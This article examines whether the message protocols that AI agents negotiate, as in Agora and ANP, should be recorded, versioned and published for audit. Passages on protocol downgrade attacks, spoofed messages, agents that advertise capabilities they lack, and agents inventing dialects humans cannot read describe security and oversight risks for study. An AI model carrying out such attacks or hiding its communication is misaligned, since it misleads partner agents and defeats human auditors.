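# Mandatory documentation and published records of protocols that AI agents negotiate

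## What is a negotiated protocol, and why require a record of it?

Mandatory documentation of negotiated protocols means that whenever AI agents agree with each other on a format for their messages, somebody must write the agreement down, number its versions, keep the text and let others inspect it. An AI agent here is a program that runs on a large language model and acts and communicates on behalf of a person or an organisation. For example, an agent that takes bookings for a tour company might ask another company's agent about the weather. Two such agents can settle on a message format in a few exchanges, write the code that handles it, and go on using it even though no person has read it.

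### What a protocol fixes, and why agents negotiate one

Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, define a protocol as "a standardised set of rules governing the format and exchange of data between systems". The rules have to cover both syntax, the form of a message, and semantics, its meaning. For example, the syntax might require a JSON object (JSON is a common plain-text notation for labelled values) with a field named "temperature" that holds a number, while the semantics specify that the number is a forecast for central London in degrees Celsius. Agents can agree on the form of a message and still interpret it differently. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, give the example of the request "Book a flight to Springfield", which can arrive intact and parse correctly even though one agent takes it to mean the city in Illinois and the other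 the one in Massachusetts. They surveyed 18 agent protocols and found that most are well equipped to deliver and structure messages but poorly equipped to check that both sides understand the same thing.

Until recently, people wrote all such rules in advance. KQML and FIPA-ACL, agent languages of the 1990s and early 2000s, had a formal semantics but depended on hand-built vocabularies, and Yuan and colleagues judge that they are often too rigid for open-ended use. A fixed interface for a single industry, like the one British banks share for account data, costs little to run but is useless outside that industry. Language models offered a way around both problems, since two agents can write to each other in English. But then every message needs a model at both ends, which costs money and takes time, and English is ambiguous.

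*A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) reports the costs from a small demonstration. Alice, an agent running on Llama 3 405B that managed bookings for guided tours of London, asked Bob, a weather agent running on GPT-4o, for forecasts. Each exchange in English cost $0.020 on average. The two agents later agreed that Alice would send a JSON object with a date and a location, and Bob would return one with a temperature, an amount of precipitation and one of four weather conditions. Negotiating this format and writing the code for both ends cost $0.043, so the format had paid for itself by the third query. No human intervened. The models and prices date from 2024, but ordinary code still costs far less to run than a language model, and that difference is the motive for negotiating.

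Most of the terms used below come from Agora, the scheme that the two agents followed. A *negotiated protocol* is a set of message formats and meanings that agents agree on, as Alice and Bob did. They could do so only because they already had a *meta-protocol*, the rules that govern how agents propose, accept and refer to protocols. In Agora, a structured message must name the protocol it follows. A *protocol document* is a text that describes a protocol fully enough for an agent to implement it. The weather document lists the fields, the units and the four permitted conditions, and ends with a sample query and reply. A *routine* is ordinary code, often written by the language model, that handles messages under a protocol without calling the model again. Bob's routine takes the date and place, queries a database and fills in three fields.

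A *hash* is a short fixed-length value that a program computes from a text. If somebody changes "°C" to "°F" in the weather document, its hash changes too, so a message that quotes the hash identifies exactly one wording. A *registry* is a database where agents store and look up protocol documents, like the three that Marro and colleagues set up for a larger test with 100 agents. A *protocol record*, which a mandate would require, is a stored protocol document together with its identifier, its date, its parties and the version before it. The record for the weather document would include the document, its hash, the date of the agreement, the names of the tour company and the weather service, and a note that there was no earlier version.

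### The rules and the traffic

A protocol record holds the rules of an exchange, while a message log holds the messages sent. Suppose an investigator has only Bob's log, which contains a reply with temperature 11, precipitation 12 and condition "cloudy". The 11 is almost certainly Celsius, because London does not get as cold as 11°F in September. But the 12 could mean millimetres of rain or a 12 per cent chance of rain, and a tour guide would act differently on each. The protocol document specifies millimetres. An investigator with only the document could not tell whether Bob replied, what figure Bob sent, or whether Bob's routine followed the document and sent millimetres.

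Software does not always follow its specification. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, is now the most widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Its specification includes the rule that servers "MUST sanitize tool outputs". *AgentRFC* (2026), a security study of five agent protocols, found that the official software kit did not do this at the time of writing, so anyone who had read only the specification would have been wrong about how the software behaved.

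People cannot always understand the messages that agents' logs record. Emergence, an AI laboratory in New York, put agents built on several companies' models into simulated societies, where within days they coined expressions that nobody had taught them. According to ČT24's *AI agenti si při komunikaci tvoří vlastní zkratky, kterým vědci často nerozumí*, a Czech report on the Guardian's coverage, one agent wrote of a paper "that ate three cold hands", meaning that three independent reviewers had checked it. The report also describes the logs of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in which some messages were in ordinary English and others were strings of abbreviations and symbols that a person could hardly decipher. Satya Nitta, Emergence's executive chair, concluded that observability is not the same as understandability, according to SmarterArticles'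 *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026).

Pressure to save words seems to have the same effect. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents handled a simulated emergency under a limit on how much they could write. Some developed non-English languages with productive rules for forming words and sentences, but only when they also had a stage for reviewing how the task had gone. *When LLMs Develop Languages* describes a method designed to produce this result. Agents devise compact notations for reasoning "without caring about human readability", and the method keeps those that give correct answers in fewer words.

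All this supports protocol records less than it seems to, because the agents at Emergence did not propose and accept their dialect under a meta-protocol. One of their phrases, "The ledger remembers", appeared more than five thousand times as it spread from agent to agent, without any moment of agreement or pair of parties that a record could have listed. A duty to record negotiated protocols would not have covered that dialect. Rule-makers could define "protocol" to include habits, but then somebody would have to find the habits in the log and write the dictionary afterwards, which is a different and much more laborious job. Records work best for traffic like Alice and Bob's, where one document is enough to decode every field of every message.

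Protocol documents are also easier to share than logs. The two companies could show the weather document to a stranger without revealing any traffic, because it contains nobody's data, while Bob's log contains the dates and places that customers asked about.

### Written, versioned, stored, published

The call for documentation bundles four demands, and agents can meet one of them while failing the next.

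Alice and Bob could have agreed on a format in conversation, each written a routine, and kept nothing else. The protocol would then exist only as two pieces of code in two companies, so the first demand is that somebody write it down. The second is versioning, because the agreement may change. If the pair later switch to Fahrenheit and somebody overwrites the old document, an investigator who uses the new one will misread every earlier entry in the log, and with more confidence than if there had been no document. Storage is a separate demand because nobody can recover a text from its hash, so an old log full of hashes is no help if the documents have disappeared. The last demand is publication, because a document can be complete, versioned and safe in the weather company's private archive while customers, competitors and regulators cannot read it. Companies probably have most reason to resist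 this demand, since a list of fields can reveal what a business knows and sells.

Some records are made only for readers' convenience. Marro and colleagues, for example, printed the whole negotiation between Alice and Bob in an appendix, and no software depended on it. Software does need other records, though sometimes only briefly. An agent that receives an Agora message under a hash it has not met before must fetch the protocol document to interpret the message. Once both sides have routines for the protocol, the hash alone is enough to pick out the right one, and messages would still work if the document disappeared. People who want the record for other reasons tend to arrive after that point. A record that a rule requires must remain available after the agents that made it stop needing it, and a design that produces documents as a by-product does not ensure this.

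### What a mandatory record would be for

The most obvious reason to require a record is to help reconstruct incidents. A dated record would let an investigator decode the log and tell whether both agents followed a bad rule or one company's routine departed from a sound one. These two faults look the same from outside, but who ought to pay may depend on which occurred.

People can also look for errors of meaning before anything has gone wrong, and the weather protocol shows what they might find. Alice accepted the final text as "simple and unambiguous", yet it defines the location only as text representing a location, so "Springfield" would pass. It also gives no time zone for "that day", no reply for a place the service does not cover, and no weather condition for fog. These gaps did no harm in a demonstration, and a human engineer might have left the same ones. But a person reading the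 text would notice them in a minute or two, even though two models that were capable by 2024 standards had negotiated and approved it. Marro and colleagues did not offer the appendix as evidence that inspection is useful, but it is rather good evidence of that.

Security reviewers can also learn a lot from documents alone. *AgentRFC* examined ACP-Client, a protocol between code editors and coding agents, and found, without needing logs, that its specification puts no limit on where an agent may write files and makes permission for running tools only advisory. Negotiation adds a danger that *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) calls a protocol downgrade attack. A hostile agent, on the pretext of compatibility, persuades its partner to accept a less secure format, such as free text instead of structured JSON. The paper discusses this attack in relation to the Agent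 Network Protocol (ANP), another scheme in which agents negotiate formats in natural language, and adds that methods for holding negotiating agents to a minimum standard of security remain unexplored. Versioned records would at least let a reviewer see that agents had switched from a structured format one week to free text the next.

Records of protocols do little against some attacks. A spoofed message, for example, can follow the agreed format exactly. OWASP (2025), a software security organisation, includes insecure communication between agents in its list of ten leading risks for agent applications, and gives the example of spoofed messages that misdirected whole groups of agents.

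The remaining purpose of a record is to let newcomers join in, and this is where a mandate adds least. Agents in Agora already have a reason to share documents, since a ready-made protocol saves them from negotiating one. Newcomers may not need a document at all, because in *GlossoGen* new agents could learn an invented language from agents that used it, and sometimes models too weak to have invented one could learn it too. A mandate would matter mainly where two companies wanted to keep a third out, which is more a competition concern than a safety one.

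### The alternatives

To avoid undocumented formats, a regulator could forbid negotiation and allow only standards that people have written. These have public specifications and help auditors. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026), a case study from the nuclear industry, points out that messages under Google's Agent2Agent standard (A2A) carry their type and structure in machine-readable fields, so an audit logger along the path can tell what action a message requests. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, argue more broadly that explicit contracts of this kind turn fragile, improvised exchanges into ones that people can govern. Both points are fair, but Yuan and colleagues found that A2A ensures only that a message is well formed. The two agents may still interpret the request differently, so an auditor who can sort messages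 by type may not know what they meant.

Human standards are also slow, and they cover only what their writers foresaw. Bucknall and colleagues describe how the committees behind OSI, the official rival to the internet's protocols in the 1980s, tried to finish complete formal specifications before anyone had built working versions. By the early 1990s, many of those committees were doing their work by email over the protocols they meant to replace. The protocols that won were also openly documented, in the Request for Comments series, and they spread without anyone mandating their use. That precedent applies poorly to negotiated protocols. An internet protocol was of little use until many strangers had implemented it, so its designers needed other people to read the documentation, whereas Alice and Bob can use their protocol without anyone else reading about it. Bucknall and colleagues also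 worry that a few people and companies already decide agent standards, and a ban on negotiation would give them more to decide.

If agents could use only natural language, there would be no separate rules to document, but the savings from negotiated protocols would be lost. In the test with 100 agents, Marro and colleagues ran 1,000 queries for $36.23 in English and for $7.67 with Agora. Natural language also doesn't reliably stay natural, as in the cold hands example, so someone would have to monitor how the agents write to enforce the rule.

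The remaining option is to require only message logs, which is roughly what existing rules do. This is reasonable while agents write in full sentences, because each message can mostly be understood on its own. In a negotiated format, messages contain only values, so a reader of the log also needs the document that defines the format, which the logging rule doesn't require anyone to keep.

### Who has proposed a requirement

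As of October 2026, no researcher, standards body or government appears to have called for operators to write down, version, store and publish every protocol their agents negotiate. The literature is young and scattered, so such a proposal may exist, but the closest texts each propose something else.

The closest is a design for a single system, presented in *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), a feasibility study. Its agents judge proposals under coordination rules that can themselves change. For each evaluation the system records "protocol identifiers and versions", and its write-once logs support "documentation of protocol modifications with associated rationales". This meets three of the four demands, and the reasons for each change are a useful addition. But these protocols are procedures for reaching a decision through rounds of discussion and a vote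 to accept or reject, not message formats between agents unfamiliar with each other. The study also describes only its own system and does not require other systems to keep such records.

*Agentic AI Systems in Electrical Power Systems Engineering* (2025) uses stronger language. It recommends "self-documenting" agent systems whose log files would include each agent's model version and the files that agents pass to one another, and it states that "All modifications must be versioned and traceable." These logs would still only record what one engineering system did.

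*Auditable Public Artifacts for Model-Independent Deliberation* (Mashayekhi, 2026) defines seven types of public document, with append-only revision, for AI systems that deliberate together. These documents make the content of the deliberation public, including claims, evidence, objections and decisions. A human author fixes the protocol in advance. The paper is an experimental Internet-Draft that expires in February 2027. Individuals can submit such drafts to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind most internet protocols, but a draft is not a standard.

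An operator could do all the logging that three official texts require or propose without keeping any protocol documents. Article 12(1) of the EU's AI Act, quoted in *Agentic process evidence* (2026), requires that high-risk systems allow for "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". OWASP's standard for verifying the security of AI systems includes the item "Verify that AI interactions are logged with session context and AI-specific telemetry." The Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities, proposes "Interoperable Logging Infrastructure", according to Wibowo and Polyzos, who compare it to the flight recorders in aircraft.

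Standards bodies are working on standards that people write. Bucknall and colleagues list an AI Agent Standards Initiative at NIST, the US standards institute, and work on agent standards at the International Telecommunication Union and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Another Internet-Draft, IETF's *AI Protocols* (2025), describes a "potential need for additional areas of protocol standardization" as agents begin to call on other agents. The AI Disclosures Project (2025) comes closer to the idea of mandatory documentation when it says that "Every networking protocol can also be thought of as a system of disclosures", but this view of protocols doesn't require anyone to disclose one.

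Agora is the reverse case. Each agreed format has a self-contained text, identified by a hash, which is what a mandate would need. But Agora does not require that text to be kept anywhere in particular. Marro and colleagues write that where the documents are stored "is entirely up to the agents".

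## How does Agora write down, name and share a protocol?

Agora leaves storage to the agents, but it specifies how a message names its protocol and how the receiver gets the protocol's text. Marro and colleagues set out these rules in a short appendix to their October 2024 paper. The rules cover a request and its reply, the naming of documents, and an optional list of the protocols that an agent supports. They do not cover negotiation, which agents carry out in ordinary English under whatever ground rules they choose.

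### A request and its reply

Suppose Alice and Bob already have their weather protocol and Alice wants a forecast. She sends Bob a JSON object over HTTPS, the encrypted connection that websites use. The `protocolHash` field contains the hash of the weather document, `protocolSources` lists addresses from which Bob can download it, and `body` contains the request as a string in the agreed format. If Alice writes in English instead, the hash is null and the list of sources must be empty, so the message doesn't point to a document and leaves a gap in any set of protocol records.

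Bob checks whether it already has a document with that hash. If not, Bob downloads the text from one of Alice's sources or from another repository, computes its hash and compares it with the one in the message. If they match, Bob has exactly the wording Alice meant, whoever hosted the file, and keeps a copy for next time. This method, called content addressing, lets two agents with no prior contact refer to the same text without a central office to assign numbers. The internet's Request for Comments series does rely on such an office, though its documents can also serve as Agora protocols. Agora uses SHA-1, an old hash function with known weaknesses.

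A matching hash is no evidence that the text is safe. Bob's model is about to read a stranger's text and perhaps write code from it. Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* that Agora's design assumes cooperative agents and has no explicit threat model (an account of who might attack the system and how).

A message that names a protocol must list at least one source, which is the closest Agora comes to a storage rule. The rule is weak because Bob no longer needs the address after getting a copy. The link could then stop working without either agent noticing, and Alice's messages would still list it.

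If Bob cannot use the protocol, the reply is a JSON object with a single field, `status`, set to "rejected". Because the object has no field for explaining the rejection, someone reading the log later could not tell whether Bob lacked a tool, found the text ambiguous or objected to it on security grounds.

Otherwise Bob works out an answer with its model, a routine or both, and returns a body and a status of "success" or "failure". Agents must use "failure" only for errors that the protocol document doesn't cover. When the document prescribes a reply for an error, the agent sends that reply and marks it "success". For example, the weather document has no reply for a place outside Bob's coverage, so a request for such a place would return "failure". If the agents added an "unknown location" message to the document, the same request would return "success". An investigator counting failures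 in Bob's log would then see fewer of them, even though the service had not improved.

These rules don't mark the moment of agreement. An agent may send a message that follows a protocol document the receiver has never seen, and the receiver can accept the protocol by answering. If Alice wrote a format alone, and Bob's model read it and replied, the two would have a working protocol without negotiating anything. A law that required a record of every "agreement" would have to define the word. The first reply that isn't "rejected" is probably the best point at which to say an agreement exists, because it is the only sign of acceptance that software can recognise.

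Agora also doesn't require a document to include a date, the names of the parties or a link to an earlier version, which a protocol record would need. A document can open with the hash and source of another document, which lets agents build one protocol on top of another. Agents could cite a previous version in the same way, but Marro and colleagues leave the best way of citing documents to future work.

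Agents can avoid some of this fetching by checking which protocols they have in common. An agent can choose to publish a list of the protocols it supports, with the sources for each hash, at a fixed address on its own server, `/.wellknown`. Alice can then compare Bob's list with its own before sending anything. The list gives the protocols Bob supports now, so it may omit any that Bob has dropped.

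### From a question in English to a document

In the weather example, Alice and Bob start without a protocol. Alice asks Bob in one English sentence for the forecast for London on 27 September 2024. Bob's model interprets the question, uses a tool to query a database, and replies that the day will be rainy, with a temperature of 11 degrees Celsius and 12 mm of precipitation.

As the questions continue and the cost of model calls rises, Alice looks for a suitable protocol that Bob already supports, finds none, and proposes to negotiate one. The transcript printed by Marro and colleagues has three messages. In the first, Alice proposes the fields and asks that they specify the exact format, ignore how the messages will travel, and assume that each side's code receives and returns a string. In the second, Bob adds the missing units, a date format of year, month and day, the four permitted weather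 conditions, and a sample exchange about New York. In the third, Alice agrees and writes out the final text under the name "Weather Forecast Query Protocol".

Bob's additions are the most useful part of the negotiation. They supply the kind of check on meaning that Yuan and colleagues found lacking in most agent protocols, but only before the protocol takes effect. Once the weather format is in force, Bob's reply has three fields and no room for a question about which Springfield a customer is going to. Agora lets agents return to English when a routine fails, but software would not detect a failure if the routine picked the wrong Springfield.

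The finished document records only the outcome of the negotiation. A reader would not learn from it that Bob chose the units, or why "foggy" isn't a permitted condition. This may not matter for a weather forecast, but in a dispute between two companies it could matter a good deal who proposed an ambiguous field and whether the other side questioned it. Somebody would have to keep the transcript as well to establish that.

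From then on, Alice sends the hash with a body containing only "London, UK" and "2024-09-27" under their field names. Each agent decides separately whether to write a routine, so one can use code while the other keeps using its model. An agent that handles a format only occasionally may never find the code worth writing. The document describes the messages but not Bob's database or model, so if Bob went offline, Alice could offer the same text to another weather service built completely differently.

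### When a protocol pays for itself

A short calculation shows why the weather protocol paid for itself so quickly, and what could change that. If *S* is the cost of setting up a protocol, *e* the cost of an exchange in English and *r* the cost of an exchange through routines, then the protocol saves money after *n* exchanges once

*n*(*e* − *r*) > *S*.

For Alice and Bob, *S* was $0.043 and *e* was $0.020. The routines call no model, so *r* is close to zero, and *n* must be greater than 0.043 / 0.020 = 2.15.

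If every model became ten times cheaper than in 2024, the ratio would still be 2.15, because *S* and *e* both consist of model calls. The ratio would change if one grew or shrank relative to the other. For example, a format with forty fields would take longer to negotiate than one with five, and models that made mistakes in the code would have to write it again. The figure also comes from a single negotiation about a very simple service.

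A documentation requirement would add a fixed cost per protocol that doesn't fall when models get cheaper. If depositing a record cost ten cents, to take an illustrative figure, the break-even point at the demonstration's prices would move from the third exchange to the eighth (0.143 / 0.020 = 7.15). If models then became ten times cheaper and the deposit did not, it would move to the fifty-third (0.1043 / 0.0020 = 52.15). A company whose agents exchange thousands of messages a day would hardly notice. But agents that expected to deal with each other only twenty times would then have a reason to stay with English, or to negotiate a protocol and not report it. So a registry needs to be automatic and very cheap, or the rule would discourage agents from negotiating the protocols it is meant to document.

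### A hundred agents and three databases

Only the larger of the paper's two demonstrations includes anything like a registry. Marro and colleagues set up 85 assistant agents, which made requests on behalf of imaginary users, and 15 server agents, which offered services such as hotel rooms, taxis and restaurant meals. GPT-4o ran 38 of the agents, Llama 3 405B ran 32 and Gemini 1.5 Pro ran 30. The assistants worked through 1,000 randomly generated queries, from today's weather to rooms in a ski resort. Some of the services, including the taxi service, were simulated, and an assistant could complete each task in one round of communication.

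The researchers set the thresholds at which agents looked for or negotiated a protocol. Each assistant counted its exchanges with a given server about a given type of task. When the count reached three, it used its model to check whether the server or a protocol database already had a suitable document. If neither did, the assistant continued in English until the fifth exchange, then negotiated a protocol and deposited it in the database. Each server counted its English exchanges with all assistants together and asked for a negotiation at ten. The researchers also gave the agents one another's addresses and determined which agents could contact which. Within these conditions, the agents negotiated the formats and wrote the code without human help.

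Each assistant was randomly assigned one of three protocol databases. The second database exchanged documents with the first and the third, which had no direct link to each other. After every ten queries, one database passed its documents to its neighbours. A document deposited in the first database therefore needed two transfers, at least ten queries apart, to reach the third. In the meantime, an assistant using the third database might find nothing suitable there or on the server, and negotiate a format of its own.

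Similar protocols arose independently in different parts of the network, which Marro and colleagues attribute to the partial isolation they had deliberately built into it. The duplicates caused no trouble for the agents, because the sender chose one of the available protocols and the receiver could download it. They would cause more trouble for a person reviewing a registry of such protocols, because two documents that differ only in calling a field "location" or "place" have unrelated hashes. The reviewer would have to compare the texts to see that the two documents do the same job, and a count of documents would overstate how many different things the agents had agreed on.

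The run in English alone cost 4.7 times as much as the run with Agora. Marro and colleagues give the share of Agora's $7.67 that went on each activity, from which the amounts in dollars follow:

| Activity | Share of cost | Cost (USD) |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating in natural language | 54% | 4.14 |
| Checking whether an existing protocol was suitable | 22% | 1.69 |
| Writing routines | 17% | 1.30 |
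| Negotiating protocols | 6% | 0.46 |

The shares add up to 99 per cent because of rounding. More than half the money still went on exchanges in English, but these were probably only a small part of the traffic. In the run without protocols a query cost 3.6 cents on average, and at that rate $4.14 pays for about 114 of the 1,000 queries. This is a rough estimate because queries varied in cost, but it suggests that about one query in nine went ahead without a protocol document. Many of these would have been early exchanges, before a pair reached its threshold, and others would have come from assistants that made only a few requests, since the researchers gave most of the traffic to a minority of users.

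The cost of checking existing documents matters most for a registry. A single negotiation is expensive because it takes several rounds, but checks were so frequent that the agents spent nearly four times as much on them as on negotiating. A store of documents is useful only if readers can find the right one cheaply. The researchers evidently ran into this problem, because they let documents in the demonstration include a machine-readable name or short description, and left open whether the Agora standard should do the same. People searching the store would need these labels too.

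The food delivery service in the demonstration shows how much bilateral documents can leave out. An assistant orders a meal from a restaurant agent, which asks a delivery agent for a driver, which in turn asks a traffic agent whether the roads are clear. Each agent knows only about its immediate partners. Marro and colleagues call the resulting chain an emergent protocol, but they don't mention any document that describes the whole chain. A registry could hold a complete and accurate document for every link even though nobody had written down that a meal order depends on traffic data. An investigator could reconstruct the chain from the messages of all four agents, if somebody had kept them.

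The demonstration is good evidence that agents built on 2024 models could write protocol documents, deposit them and use ones that other agents had written. It is also evidence that they will do so to save money, without being required to, at least in a network that researchers have set up for the purpose. It is much weaker evidence about records. The databases existed to make communication cheaper, and the results concern how well they did that. They operated for one run of 1,000 queries, so nobody learned whether the documents would still be available a year later. The paper reports that eight queries failed, all because Google's interface to Gemini did not respond, but it gives no count of wrong answers. The researchers did not ask anyone to use the stored documents to explain what the agents had done, find a fault or check for an insecure format.

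### Use and testing since 2024

Agora now has an early software library. In June 2026 the *agora protocol* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, offered version 0.2.0, described it as in "Open Beta" and warned users to expect breaking changes. The example on the page is again a weather service. The programmer writes one function for the sender, which specifies a temperature in degrees Celsius, and another for the receiver, which looks up a temperature as a whole number with no unit. A protocol document between these two agents would have to state the unit, but only the sender's function suggests what it is, and the receiver has the data.

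It is hard to tell how widely Agora is used. Anbiaee and colleagues chose it as one of four protocols that had "begun to see practical integration", but they were describing the whole group, which includes MCP and A2A, so the remark is weak evidence of Agora's own use. They also observe that research on Agora has mostly been about efficiency and scale.

*ProtocolBench* (Du, Su and colleagues, 2025), the most direct independent test of Agora's performance, compared it with A2A, ANP and IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP). The researchers used version 0.2.0 of the library and gave every protocol the same model and tasks. In one test, a coordinator distributed 1,000 questions among four workers. Agora averaged 13.14 seconds per question, the slowest of the four protocols, while ACP averaged 9.66. In another, the researchers repeatedly shut down three of eight agents and let them rejoin.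 Afterwards, the agents on Agora found answers at 81 per cent of their earlier rate, compared with 99 per cent for A2A.

Du and colleagues attribute the delay partly to the step in which an agent uses the hash to choose and validate a routine, which is unnecessary when every request is of the same type. They may be right, but they also found that Agora's encoding and decoding took only about 4 milliseconds per message with four workers. Most of the 3.5-second difference must therefore come from something else, perhaps extra calls to the model.

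These results do not contradict the savings that Marro and colleagues reported, because the two papers measured different things. In a further test, on questions about documents, a planning program fixed the agents' workflow in advance. The agents still had to name a protocol in every message, but they had no opportunity to gain from negotiating one. Du and colleagues acknowledge that Agora's extra layer is worth having when agents need to negotiate or govern their routines, which these agents did not. The comparison is useful for a company choosing software for a fixed internal task, but it does not show whether negotiation still saves money with newer models. *The Cost of a Hop*, an October 2026 benchmark of A2A and another protocol called NLIP, still cites ProtocolBench as the closest earlier work.

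Du and colleagues connect Agora's hashes with oversight. Their glossary gives `protocolHash` as an example of a feature that can "make interactions auditable and reproducible", and in a sample entry from their benchmark for choosing protocols, Agora is the correct choice for a component with the role of "auditor". This reading of the design is reasonable because a hash identifies the text an auditor would need. But their four test scenarios measured answer quality, speed, recovery from failures and resistance to attacks on the connection, and none included an audit.

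## What do ANP and other negotiation schemes keep?

Agora leaves the negotiation to the agents, while the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) sets out steps for it. An open-source community develops ANP. *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (Chang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes its three layers. The lowest handles identity and encryption, and the highest lets agents describe themselves and find one another. The middle layer is the meta-protocol, which is based on the same reasoning as Agora.

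### From a request to live traffic

If Alice and Bob had negotiated their weather format under ANP, Alice would have begun with a natural-language request describing what it needs, what it will send and what it expects back, and proposing candidate protocols. A candidate generally covers the transport, the data format and how to process the data. Chang and colleagues describe the request in prose, without field names or an identifier, so the only text at this stage is a message that each agent may or may not save.

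Bob's model compares the request with what Bob can do. Bob refuses if it has no forecasts to offer. If it can help but objects to the candidates, it sends others, and the rounds continue until the agents agree or give up. Like the transcript of an Agora negotiation, these messages would show who proposed each field. But the steps don't require a final message that restates the whole agreement. If Bob proposes a format and Alice replies "fine, but in Celsius", the protocol is spread over two messages. Agora avoids this because the agents need one complete text to compute a hash.

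Each agent then writes and deploys its own code. Their traffic now depends on those two programs, so both agents could delete their records of the negotiation without causing any messages to fail.

The agents negotiate test data and use it to test the code together before they go live. This step, which Agora's rules lack, could produce the most useful text. A test request for Springfield, with the reply that both agents accepted, would show which Springfield they meant. Testing also makes it harder to date the agreement. The agents debug the protocol as well as the code, so the format can change after both have accepted it, and a record made at acceptance might describe a version that they never used live. It would be safer to make the record when live use starts.

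If needs change, the agents repeat the same steps. Chang and colleagues don't say what happens to the earlier agreement, so Bob could switch to inches and immediately delete everything about millimetres.

In ANP and other negotiation schemes, agents "can save the results" of a negotiation to avoid the time and expense of negotiating afresh for every exchange. They can reuse a saved result as a finished protocol or as a candidate in the next negotiation. They can also share results for others to look up. Saving and sharing are both optional.

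ANP is stricter about signatures. An agent needs a person's explicit approval, such as a fingerprint or password, to transfer money or disclose private information, and Chang and colleagues want complete logs of every sensitive signing operation so that people can audit it afterwards. Their examples of high-risk operations don't include agreeing on a format. An auditor might therefore find a thorough record that a person approved a payment of 500, but no record of whether the amount was in dollars or cents.

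The identity layer could supply the names of the parties, which Agora's documents lack. Each ANP agent has a decentralised identifier (DID), a type standardised by the web consortium W3C, with public keys that others can use to check a signature. If Alice and Bob both signed the final text, a stranger could verify that both had accepted it. Chang and colleagues use these signatures to authenticate requests, but not to sign agreements. For privacy, they also recommend that users and agents have separate identifiers for separate purposes, such as shopping and food delivery. A signed record might then name a party that nobody outside the company could recognise.

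An intermediary could not easily keep the record for them either. ANP allows agents to encrypt their messages end to end. When they do, a platform that forwards the negotiation cannot read it, so only Alice and Bob have the text.

### Why would an agent upload a protocol?

Chang and colleagues have not worked out how to give agents an economic reason to upload their results or how agents should settle on a consensus protocol, which they say "still requires in-depth research".

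In the weather example, Bob's next customer can skip the negotiation if Alice uploads the format, but Alice gains nothing. Bob has a better reason to upload it, since otherwise Bob must negotiate with every new customer. But a hundred negotiations would cost the two sides together only $4.30, at the $0.043 that the format cost in the Agora demonstration. ANP's joint testing would add to this, and a complicated format would cost more, but for a simple service the sums are so small that payment probably wouldn't change much. The software's default setting and a company's reluctance to show competitors what data it sells may matter more.

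Paying for each document could also backfire, because it would reward agents for uploading near-copies. The Agora test with 100 agents produced duplicates even without a reward. A registry could instead pay each time another agent reused a document. That would favour formats that many agents want, so it might also help agents converge on a consensus protocol. But it would pay nothing for a format that two companies use only with each other, and an investigator might need exactly that document because nobody else has a copy. Even if this incentive worked, only a duty to keep records could cover such documents.

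### What an agent offers and what two agents agreed

ANP routinely publishes one kind of document, the agent description. This is a profile of a single agent, which Chang and colleagues compare to a business card. The description gives the agent's name and owner, the services it offers, the addresses and protocols through which others can reach it, its security requirements and, optionally, a contact for human help. The format is JSON-LD, a form of JSON that links field names to shared public definitions, so that "Service" has the same meaning in every description.

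Other agents can find these documents in two ways. A company can list them at a fixed address on its own website, `/.well-known/agent-descriptions`, so anyone who knows the domain name can fetch the list. An agent can also register with a search service, which periodically fetches the latest version of its document.

Bob's description would identify Bob as a provider of weather forecasts. It would not normally contain the four permitted conditions or the date format, which Bob worked out with Alice. A company writes its own description and publishes it to attract strangers, but the two parties to a negotiated protocol may not want to publish it. An operator could list negotiated formats among the protocols its agent supports, much as in Agora's optional list, but Chang and colleagues don't require this. A regulator who read every agent description on the internet could learn a lot about which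 services exist and still be unable to read a message between two of them.

A description can also be wrong. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026), a study of how attacks spread through groups of agents, includes attacks in which an agent advertises a tool, data source or permission that it doesn't have. The attacking agent needs no stolen password, because every participant is allowed to publish a description. A negotiated protocol gives a partner at least some chance to object before using it.

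Later work on ANP has added protections for descriptions. *Framework for AI Agent Networks* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2025) adapts ANP for use in a telecom operator's network. A member of the ANP community wrote the draft with engineers from Huawei and China's three big mobile operators. It requires security settings in every description and includes a cryptographic proof against tampering. In one of its two registration modes, a central server stores each agent's version number, supported protocols and skills, including the input that each skill requires. Such a server would also be a natural place to deposit negotiated protocols, but the parameters that agents register do not include any. The draft expired in April 2026 and is not a standard.

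### Where the meta-protocol stands in late 2026

Negotiation seems to have become a marginal part of ANP. In October 2026 Liu and colleagues called the meta-protocol "optional", and the typical exchange they describe doesn't use it. A caller starts from a readable name, an identifier or the known address of a description. It checks the other agent's identity, reads the description, and calls a method listed in an OpenRPC file, a machine-readable list of methods with their inputs and outputs. In the telecom draft, agents similarly register, find one another and send requests, with no stage for negotiating a format.

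Liu and colleagues were testing attacks, and the telecom draft covers only agents registered in the same operator's network, so none of this evidence measures what operators do in general. Still, a caller can use a published method at once, while negotiation takes several rounds, new code and a test. Probably few callers negotiate when the method they need is already published.

In an ordinary ANP exchange, the OpenRPC file serves as the protocol document, and an investigator would need it to read the log. The operator has to publish it because callers cannot use the service without it, but the operator can replace it at any time. Since one company wrote the file alone, a rule limited to protocols that agents negotiate would not cover it. A rule-maker who wants messages to be decodable would do better to require a record of any format in use, whoever wrote it.

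A group of Internet-Drafts from March 2026 also uses the name Agent Network Protocol. *Agent Internet Protocol (AIP)* (Song and Yuan, 2026) lists four core documents, which cover message delivery, service invocation, naming, and agent description and discovery. None covers protocol negotiation, and Song and Yuan write that "no additional specification is required for baseline interoperability".

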